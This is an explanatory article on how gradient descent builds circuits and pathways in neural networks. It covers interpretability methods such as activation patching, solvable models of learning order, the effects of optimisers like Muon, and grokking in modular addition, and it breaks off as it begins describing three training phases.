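# Gradient descent and the formation of task-specific circuits in trained neural networks

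## Circuits, modules and gradient descent

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers decide how the weights fit together and how training will change them, but not their final values. Training starts from random weights and alters them a little at a time until the network makes few errors on its examples. Researchers who take the finished network apart often find small groups of units and connections, usually called circuits, that do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves in a picture or continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in a text. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, exists because developers only have to design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems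 in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

In a hand-coded system, by contrast, a person directly chose the program's rules or the network's weights. One example is MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that systems of this kind can display the rule they executed.

### The gradient step

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns every negative sum into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. When a trained network runs, its activations vary with the input while its weights stay the same.

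Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network currently is. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, subtracts the result from that weight, and repeats this for each batch of examples. The procedure contains no instruction about tasks, parts or circuits.

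Why it builds chains of parts anyway is visible in a network with only two weights. The first weight multiplies the input and the second multiplies the result, so the output is y = w₂·w₁·x. Let the input x be 1, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error, ½(y − 1)². The chain rule of calculus gives

gradient on w₁ = (y − 1) · w₂ · x

gradient on w₂ = (y − 1) · w₁ · x

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. Some values:

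| w₁ | w₂ | Output y | Gradient on w₁ | Gradient on w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.099 | −0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.475 | −0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.171 | −0.171 |

A negative gradient means that the step raises the weight. In the second and third rows, w₁ has the same value and the output is almost equally wrong, but w₁ changes nearly five times as fast when w₂ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w₁ to about 0.148 instead of 0.110. In the first row, w₂ is zero, so w₁ does not move, however large the error. The sign of w₂ also determines which way w₁ moves. If w₂ were −0.5, the gradient on w₁ would be +0.525, and the step would push w₁ down towards negative values, where the product of the two weights is positive.

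Gradient descent therefore strengthens a weight only as part of a pathway, a chain of connections from input to output. Each step strengthens a link in proportion to how well the rest of the chain already works, so longer chains start more slowly. With three weights in a row, all at 0.1, the gradient on the first is only about −0.01. As the last row of the table shows, the error shrinks as the output nears the target, and learning slows for every weight on the path.

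This toy model has no nonlinearity. In a real network, the gradient is still a product along the chain, but the neurons between two weights also contribute factors. A neuron whose output is stuck at zero on some input contributes a factor of zero, so no gradient passes through it for that input.

### The layout of a transformer

Most research on circuits in language models concerns transformers, the design behind current models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has its own stream, which is a running total. Every later part of the network computes something from the stream and adds the result back. The stream does no processing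 itself. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two sorts of part. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position that it can draw on, and the match between query and key determines what share of its input comes from where; the shares add up to one. What it brings over is a further vector, the value, which one more matrix converts before the head adds it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to take information from is separable from the choice of what to take, because different weights govern the two. The other part is the MLP block. It handles each position separately, spreading the stream's vector over a much larger set of neurons (typically four times as many as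 the stream has numbers), applying the nonlinear function, and compressing the result again. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write a layer acting on the stream h as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attention(h) is the sum over all heads in the layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

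Because every part adds its output to the stream, an MLP block in layer 20 can still read the output of a head in layer 2 unless something in between has cancelled it, and chains can skip any number of layers. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. They expanded the whole network into a sum with one term for each end-to-end path, where each term was the product of the weight matrices along that path. Each term has the same form as the two-weight network, with matrices in place of numbers. A head that copies something useful into the stream therefore gets little reinforcement for it until a later part uses the copy, unless the copy already improves the final scores directly.

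### What counts as a circuit

The idea of taking networks apart in this way goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article about the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* made three speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Its best-known example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. People could interpret the weights leading into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights were positive along the shape of the curve and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation by setting weights by hand to match it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones. They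 also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and such mixed responses have been a problem for the field ever since.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. This definition doesn't specify the size of a "part", and what researchers find depends heavily on the size they choose. In the 2020 article, the parts were neurons or combinations of neurons. In work on transformers, they are often components, meaning single attention heads and whole MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five language models, which each have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

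### How researchers identify one

The simplest test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a part's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees what the network can no longer do. Ablation is a blunt test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations represent many facts at once, including that the text is English, that it makes a statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a part hurts the answer if the part handles any of these facts. Later parts may also never normally receive an activation of zero, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than from losing the part's work.

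Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a part's activity with that part's activity on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains a three-run version to non-specialists. The experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the normal answer. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the first run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

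Which parts of the model patching finds depends on the choice of the second input. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the Colosseum prompt with one about the Louvre to find where the model processes the landmark, and with an Italian version to find where it processes the language. They also vary "in the city of" against "in the country of" to find what selects the kind of answer. Patching can't detect a part that does the same thing on both inputs, because swapping its activity changes nothing. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts that process the two people but misses any part that establishes that the answer is a country.

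The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Copying activity from a normal run into a run on an altered input tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the part is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that these tests can give different results. In the first, part C produces the answer only when both A and B are working. Restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still wrong, so the sufficiency test misses both parts, while the necessity test finds both. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Breaking A alone changes nothing because B is enough, so the necessity test misses both. The first circuit shows that a part can hold relevant information even if restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* is therefore too quick to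 interpret an unchanged output as meaning that the relevant information lay elsewhere in the network.

Real networks also have components that cover for others, as B does for A. Some attention heads do little for a task until an experimenter disables the head that normally does it, and then they take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating the original head would then show only about 30% of its contribution, so the head would still be detectable but would look much less important than it is.

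Patching also has a cost, because every part needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (activation on the comparison input − activation on the original input) × gradient

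The gradient here is the rate at which some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer, changes with the part's activation. It is different from the gradient that training uses to change weights. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every part at once.

However, a gradient describes only small changes, and Kramár and colleagues found two cases in which attribution therefore misses important parts. The first is when attention is saturated, so that a head draws almost everything from one position. That position's share of attention follows an S-shaped curve and is then on the flat top. Where the share is 0.998, the slope is about 0.0025, so the formula gives a fall of 0.02 for a change of −8 in the underlying match, while the true fall is 0.88. The second is when a part has two opposite effects that nearly cancel. If it adds 10 to a score directly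 and takes away 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but overestimating the second figure by ten per cent reduces the estimate to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues propose fixes for both cases, and they recommend using attribution as a filter, then doing real patching on the parts that score highest. Patching these parts rules out those that only seemed important, but it cannot recover a part whose estimate was wrongly close to zero, so they add a statistical test on random groups of the remaining parts.

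A candidate circuit as a whole can also be tested for necessity and sufficiency. It is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit carries activity from the altered input. Removing any large set of parts does harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. A circuit can also pass the sufficiency test while relying on outside parts that happen to behave alike on the original and altered inputs. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

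### Three separate claims

If a circuit does well on all of these tests, then the network has a circuit for the task. The claims that this circuit serves only that task and that the whole network is made up of modules each need their own evidence, though people often talk as if they were already established.

Specialisation is the degree to which a part of a model matters for one task or domain and not for others. Showing that a circuit serves only its task therefore requires testing it on other tasks too. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's parts by attribution and, in their main analysis, kept the top tenth. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all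 the tasks.

Circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were stable, and a median of 88.6 per cent of the circuit for a single example came from the common task circuit. They also mattered causally for most tasks, but removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made up of single neurons were more task-specific but less stable. Removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but only 3.9 per cent of the circuit for a single example came from the common set. A second attribution method gave the same contrast, with somewhat different figures.

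Some of this is expected, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and superposition (the storage of more features than there are neurons) lets it hold even more features, so most tasks will need most of the important blocks. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was an exception at this coarse scale. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit of its paired task cut accuracy on addition by 95 per cent, against 25 per cent on other tasks. Whether a task's circuit counts as specialised also depends partly on how its boundary is drawn. The component circuits that the two attribution methods produced for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks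 had an overlap of 0.56.

The claim about modules is stronger still. A module is a group of parts that work closely together and depend little on the rest of the network. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons without forming two modules, if each set of neurons constantly used what the other had added to the residual stream. A network could also divide cleanly into modules that did not each belong to a single task, for instance if one of them retrieved facts for every task that needed them. Identifying modules therefore requires examining the connections between groups across the whole network, as measures of modularity do. The divisions in the architecture cannot replace this analysis. Sharkey and colleagues hold that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers, since single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things.

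The gradient step also gives no reason to expect parts that serve only one task. If w₁ in the small example feeds two second weights, one for each of two tasks, and all three weights start at 0.1, the gradient on w₁ is the sum of the two tasks' contributions, −0.198. The shared weight therefore changes twice as fast as a weight serving one task would. Separate pathways have the advantage only when the two tasks pull the shared weight in opposite directions, because their contributions then cancel.

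## Why some pathways in a network grow before others

In the two-weight network, a chain that already worked a little improved faster than one that hardly worked at all. In a full-sized network, which has many chains and many things to learn, the same rule affects which regularities in the data the network learns first and which chains end up carrying them. For a few simplified kinds of network, theorists can solve the equations of training and calculate the order of learning in advance.

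### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so it can only compute what a single layer could. Its training is more complicated, though, because the weights in different layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the case with two layers of weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

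They start from the table of correlations between every input and every output. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links one weighted combination of inputs to one weighted combination of outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that the initial weights give each pattern its own direction in the hidden layer. The patterns then do not interfere, and each one trains like a separate two-weight network with s as its target:

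dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁)

These are the gradient steps from the earlier example, made very small. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1 one unit of time is ten steps. The output depends on the product a = w₂w₁, which is how strongly the network currently expresses the pattern. The product rule of calculus gives da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). Training never changes the difference w₁² − w₂², so weights that start equal stay equal, and each square is then equal to a. The growth law is therefore

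da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and its solution from a starting value a₀ is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. The pattern reaches half its full strength at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, two patterns of strength 3 and 1 develop as follows:

| Time t | Pattern with s = 3 | Pattern with s = 1 |
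|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The stronger pattern reaches half its strength at t = 1.33, when the weaker one is still at about 0.014. The weaker one reaches half its strength at t = 3.45. The loss plateaus, falls sharply, plateaus again and falls again. The weaker pattern grows at an almost constant percentage rate from the beginning, including during the plateaus, when it is too small to affect the loss.

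*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) illustrates these patterns with a small dataset of eight items and fifteen properties arranged like a family tree. All eight items share one property, and each half of the tree, each pair and each single item has a property of its own. The strongest pattern, with s = √15 or about 3.87, is the average profile of all the items. One pattern of strength √7 separates the two halves of the tree, two of strength √3 separate the pairs within each half, and four of strength 1 separate the items within each pair. Starting from 0.001, the patterns reach half strength at times 1.07, 1.49, 2.15 and 3.45, in order from strongest to weakest. The network therefore learns broad categories before narrow ones, although nothing in the training procedure specifies categories.

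If the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every pattern, a pattern's strength also affects whether the network learns it at all. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli note that with N hidden neurons, the only stable end point is the one where the network has learned the N strongest patterns.

They checked their formula in simulations on a larger tree, with 32 items and 1,000 properties. Linear networks that started from small random weights, without the special arrangement the derivation requires, followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer also followed them reasonably well, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

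### Depth and the winning pathway

In these calculations each pattern had one pathway. Now let two pathways run side by side from the same inputs to the same outputs, with the network adding up what they produce. Both receive the same error, which is s minus their combined strength. If all the weights along a pathway are equal to w, then each weight's gradient contains all the others as factors, so the growth law is

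two layers: dw/dt = w × error

three layers: dw/dt = w² × error

Suppose one pathway starts with weights of 0.02 and the other with weights of 0.01. With two layers, both grow by the same percentage in any short interval, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. With three layers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the weight w. The first pathway therefore initially grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and the difference in rates increases as its lead grows. The equation implies that 1/w falls by the same amount in both pathways. When the first pathway's weights grow from 0.02 to 1, its 1/w falls from 50 to 1, so the second's falls from 100 to 51. The second pathway's weights are then 1/51, and the ratio is 51 to 1.

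Carrying the same calculation to greater depths, and holding the error at 1 to work out the times, gives:

| Layers in each pathway | Time for the leader's weights to reach 1 | Ratio of weights at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 51 to 1 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 87 to 1 |
| 7 | 62.5 million | 99 to 1 |

In a seven-layer network, the follower's weights are still close to 0.01 when the leader has learned the pattern. By then the error is close to zero, so the follower almost stops growing. The ratios between the two pathways' weights don't depend on the error, because it multiplies both growth rates equally. Their contributions to the output differ even more than their weights, since a pathway's strength is the product of its weights. The follower still carries a fifth of the pattern in a two-layer network, but less than one part in 100,000 in a three-layer network.

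Shi and colleagues derived the general form of this relation for strong patterns and simulated pairs of pathways with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. On the eight-item dataset, two-layer pathways shared each pattern roughly evenly. The split was uneven with three or four layers, and with seven, each of the strongest patterns was concentrated in one pathway. Networks with ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, and networks with tanh neurons showed the same trend.

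Small random differences in the initial weights determine which pathway comes to carry each pattern. In an infinitely wide network, both pathways would start exactly equal and share every pattern equally at any depth. At finite width, the random differences break the tie, and a different random start can send the same pattern to the other pathway. Shi and colleagues describe the result in their summary as specialised pathways, which is a little stronger than their analysis supports. Depth concentrates each pattern mainly in one pathway, but as they point out, several unrelated patterns can still end up in the same one.

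### Why shared pathways learn faster

Being useful for more of the training data gives some pathways a better advantage than luck does. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied this in gated deep linear networks, where gates switch groups of neurons or connections on or off depending on the input. The network is linear for any one setting of the gates, so the earlier mathematics still applies, but it can compute nonlinear functions because different inputs open different pathways. The gradient on each weight matrix is a sum with one term for every open path that runs through it, so a matrix on more paths learns faster, other things being equal.

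The main example is a routing task with M sources of input and M destinations for output, like a system that must connect several senses to several kinds of response. Every source represents the same few items in its own code, and the correct output for a given item is the same at every destination. Each source has its own input weights, each destination has its own output weights, and all routes share one hidden weight matrix. With seven sources and seven destinations, there are 49 routes. The experimenters trained each source with only four destinations, so training covered 28 routes. All 28 passed through the hidden matrix, but only four passed through each source's input matrix. The hidden matrix learned faster, and its singular values grew √7 times as large as those in the input and output layers.

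After training, an item produced the same hidden activity whichever source it came from, and the network gave the right answers on all 21 routes it had not been trained on. The hidden layer was large enough to hold separate solutions for separate routes, which would have fitted the training data equally well. Saxe and colleagues explain why the shared solution forms instead by comparing how fast pathways grow. At equal weights and equal error, the hidden layer of a pathway shared by P routes grows at a rate proportional to P, and its input and output layers grow at a rate proportional to √P. With ten sources and ten destinations, a pathway that serves all 100 routes has a hidden layer that grows 100 times as fast as that of a pathway dedicated to a single route, and outer layers that grow ten times as fast. If both kinds exist in the same network, the shared pathway removes most of the error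 before the dedicated ones have grown. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a "neural race".

The advantage depends on how many routes appear in training. In the simulations with ten sources, the shared solution reliably dominated once each source had trained with about 40 per cent of the destinations. Below that, answers on routes not seen in training were often wrong. Experiments with up to 10,000 routes, using rotated and permuted versions of the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, gave a similar threshold.

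However, the researchers set the gates by hand and chose a task in which every route needs the same mapping from items to answers. The race explains why training finds common structure when the task has it. If two routes needed opposite responses to the same hidden activity, their contributions to the shared gradient would cancel, as in the earlier example of one weight that feeds two tasks.

### Mixed selectivity in ReLU networks

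A ReLU neuron also has a kind of gate, since a negative sum switches it off, but training has to find the gates because the same weights determine both when the neuron is on and what it computes. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for gated linear networks that reproduce a given ReLU network's output throughout training. Such a network always exists, because the experimenter can set its gates to copy each neuron's on-off behaviour. It is informative only if a few gate settings are enough, since each group of neurons that switch together can then count as one pathway.

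The first example uses four data points that a network can classify with either a straight boundary or a nonlinear rule that treats each point separately. A margin Δ sets how far apart the two classes are for the straight boundary. The ReLU network's loss followed that of whichever gated network learned faster, the one using the straight boundary or the one using the nonlinear rule. The nonlinear rule was faster when Δ was below √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the ReLU network then adopted it even though a straight boundary would have worked. Learning speed explains this result better than a general preference for simple solutions would.

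Their larger task bears more directly on the question of separate modules. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Training produced a common pathway that was always on and three pathways that were each on in two of the three contexts. A person designing the network might well give it one common part and one part for each context, but no neuron in the trained network was specific to a single context. Neuroscientists call this kind of response to combinations of conditions mixed selectivity.

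It may seem odd that such pathways can produce an answer for one context alone. Take a property that an object has only in context A, so that the output should be 1 in A and 0 in B and C. The common pathway learns the average, 1/3. The other three make up the difference:

| Pathway | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On in A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | off |
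| On in A and C | 1/3 | off | 1/3 |
| On in B and C | off | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every pathway contributes errors in some contexts, and other pathways cancel them. An experimenter who ablated the pathway for A and B would damage the answers in both contexts and find no part of the network specific to context A.

Speed again explains this arrangement. Jarvis and colleagues show that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway's data never strengthens its strongest pattern, so a pathway with a wider range of uses learns at least as fast as a narrower one. They also show, partly by proof and partly by simulating the two remaining candidates, that no other arrangement available to the ReLU network would have learned this task as quickly. A version with one pathway per context was slower. With four and five contexts, sharing increased, and each contextual pathway was on in all contexts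 except one. Adding a second hidden layer did not produce separate modules. Every neuron in the first layer was on for every input, and the second layer again had a common pathway and others that were on in two of the three contexts.

The pathways are still structured, because large groups of neurons switch on and off together and each group learns particular patterns. The result suggests that these groups need not match the categories people would use to describe the task.

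### From one plateau to the next

The order in which a network learns patterns can be described geometrically using saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in at least one direction. One such point is where all the weights are zero. Training that starts near it moves slowly at first, then follows the direction of fastest growth and learns one pattern. This brings the network near another saddle point, where it has learned that pattern but the weights for the others are still close to zero. The repeated plateaus and drops in the loss are known as saddle-to-saddle learning.

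Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the description into an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. They divide the hidden neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones, which affect the output. The residual is the difference between the right output and the current one. A dormant neuron's utility is the average, over the data, of its output multiplied by the residual, so it is high when the neuron would supply what the network is missing. The algorithm runs as follows:

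1. Every neuron starts dormant.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction of highest utility that it can reach, while its weights grow at a rate that depends on its utility. The residual stays fixed, because dormant neurons are too weak to change it.
3. The first neuron to reach a threshold size becomes active.
4. The active neurons adjust together to reduce the loss until they can reduce it no further. A neuron can fall back to dormancy during this step.
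5. The remaining error becomes the new residual, and the cycle returns to step 2. It ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a minimum.

Step 2 works because small weights change direction much faster than they change size. An ordinary neuron's weights turn at a rate that does not depend on their size, but grow at a rate proportional to it. At a size of 0.001, they turn roughly a thousand times faster than they grow. The direction, which determines what the neuron computes, therefore settles long before the neuron has any visible effect. The time it then takes to grow depends on its utility, U. If U is constant, the neuron reaches size 1 after ln(1000)/(2U), which is 2.3 for a utility of 1.5 and 6.9 for a utility of 0.5.

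At each round in a deep linear network, the algorithm picks the strongest pattern the network has not yet learned, which reproduces the order given by the 2013 solution. The unit that activates is a direction in the hidden layer, spread over many neurons. Kunin and colleagues found that single neurons were the wrong unit for these networks because many different sets of weights implement the same function. The algorithm also predicts the order in which frequencies appear in a network that learns modular addition.

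It also covers a simplified transformer, with attention heads but no nonlinear functions, which learns to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input. The key and query of each inactive head turn towards the direction of greatest variation in the inputs that no active head yet covers. One head becomes active, the loss drops, and the remaining heads turn towards the next direction. A head's output is a product of three learned quantities (value, key and query), so its size follows the same law as the weights in a three-layer pathway. A head that starts twice as large as another can therefore end up fitting a direction almost alone.

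Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches real gradient descent in one restricted type of linear network as the initial weights approach zero. They conjecture the same match for fully connected linear networks and support it with simulations, but no general proof exists yet.

### Assumptions that large models break

All of this requires small initial weights. If both patterns in the opening example start at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the pattern with s = 1 is half learned at the outset and the one with s = 3 is half learned by t = 0.27, so the long wait between them disappears. In the routing task, networks with large initial weights learned every practised route and failed on the others. Their random connections already supplied enough features to fit the training data, so the hidden layer changed little and never developed a shared code. Developers of deep networks have a strong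 reason to avoid tiny initial weights, because they slow training, as the times in the table of depths show. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli conclude that starting with strong pathways is crucial for fast training. Training still gives large models features that random weights lack, such as curve detectors, so these models lie somewhere between the small-weight and large-weight cases that theorists can solve.

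The assumption that the network is linear also fails. The 2013 analysis by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli may describe a tanh network early in training, when its sums are small and the function is nearly a straight line, but they don't expect it to stay accurate after that. Gated networks extend the mathematics only when someone can identify a manageable number of gate settings. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a gated network with many pathways becomes as hard to interpret as the original. The theory already fitted less exactly when they added a second hidden layer, because pathways lined up with the patterns in the data at different times in different runs.

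The algorithm of Kunin and colleagues covers only two layers of weights. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how deeper networks escape the first saddle. Transformers are harder to analyze because their residual stream lets paths of many lengths run through the same head, and no single growth law applies to them all. The loss curves of networks in practical use also often lack visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions, which is plausible but hard to check from the curve alone.

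This account also assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, which makes strong patterns and shared pathways grow faster. But developers of large models rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam, long the standard method, rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, makes every pattern within a weight matrix's update equally large. In practice, gradient descent also takes finite steps on random batches of data, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that this noise can erase some effects of the initial weights that smooth, continuous training might preserve.

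In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that in a two-layer linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon, the weights for all patterns grow at the same constant rate. A weight w that starts near zero is proportional to the training time t, and the pattern's strength in the network is proportional to t², so a pattern with final strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s. The pattern with s = 1 now finishes before the one with s = 3, and training no longer passes from saddle to saddle. In the simplified transformer, the heads all learn at the same time instead of one by one.

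The choice of optimiser also affected whether the network learned shared structure. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task with seven sources and seven destinations, and trained only 14 of the 49 routes. Ordinary gradient descent on random batches still found the shared solution and answered correctly on the other 35, although 14 routes is below the 40 per cent threshold in the earlier experiments. Simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but memorised them separately and failed on most of the rest. A two-layer transformer with standard attention also failed to generalise to related but unseen data when trained with the full version of Muon, but succeeded when trained with gradient descent.

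Learning the strongest pattern first can help or hurt. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. When the pixel was faint, classifiers trained with gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and did better on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, classifiers trained with gradient descent learned it first, and those trained with Muon did better.

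## How a memorising network comes to compute modular addition

Researchers can follow a circuit's development from random weights to a finished algorithm more completely for modular addition than for any other task. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, usually a prime. With p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 = 1 because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

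The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 4 comes after 3. For addition modulo p, the full set of examples is a table with p rows and p columns, and training normally uses only some of its cells. A network can memorise those cells and still be unable to fill in the others.

### Adding angles on a circle

Trained networks fill in the missing cells with a method based on rotation. The p numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, and adding a number means turning by its angle. A full turn changes nothing, so the final position gives the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Their sum, 411.4 degrees, is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1.

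The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Standard identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then needs a score for every candidate answer c:

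cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The terms cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed output weights. Only the products of terms in a with terms in b require a nonlinear part of the network.

The score is 1 for the right answer, where a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, and lower for every other answer. One frequency leaves some wrong answers close behind, so the network adds the scores from several. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the three distinct frequencies give:

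| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With any single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so combining the frequencies increases the margin to 3.5. Combining them matters more for larger p. When p = 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers scores within 0.002 of the right one.

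### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this one. For division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They called this delayed jump grokking. The delay was much longer with less training data. When the task was combining permutations of five items, and 25 to 30 per cent of the table was used for training, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent.

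In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the addition table for p = 113, with strong weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all the weights. The finished network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 433 of the 512 neurons in its MLP block, a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variation.

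"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" tested the rotation method by looking for waves in the weights and by running ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The paper also identified ten directions in the MLP activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that carried the information used to produce the output. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

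Knowing the final circuit let them measure how much of it existed earlier in training. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the output and tests how well the network does with them alone. *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and tests the rest on the training examples. A memorised solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it. The two measures divided training into three phases:

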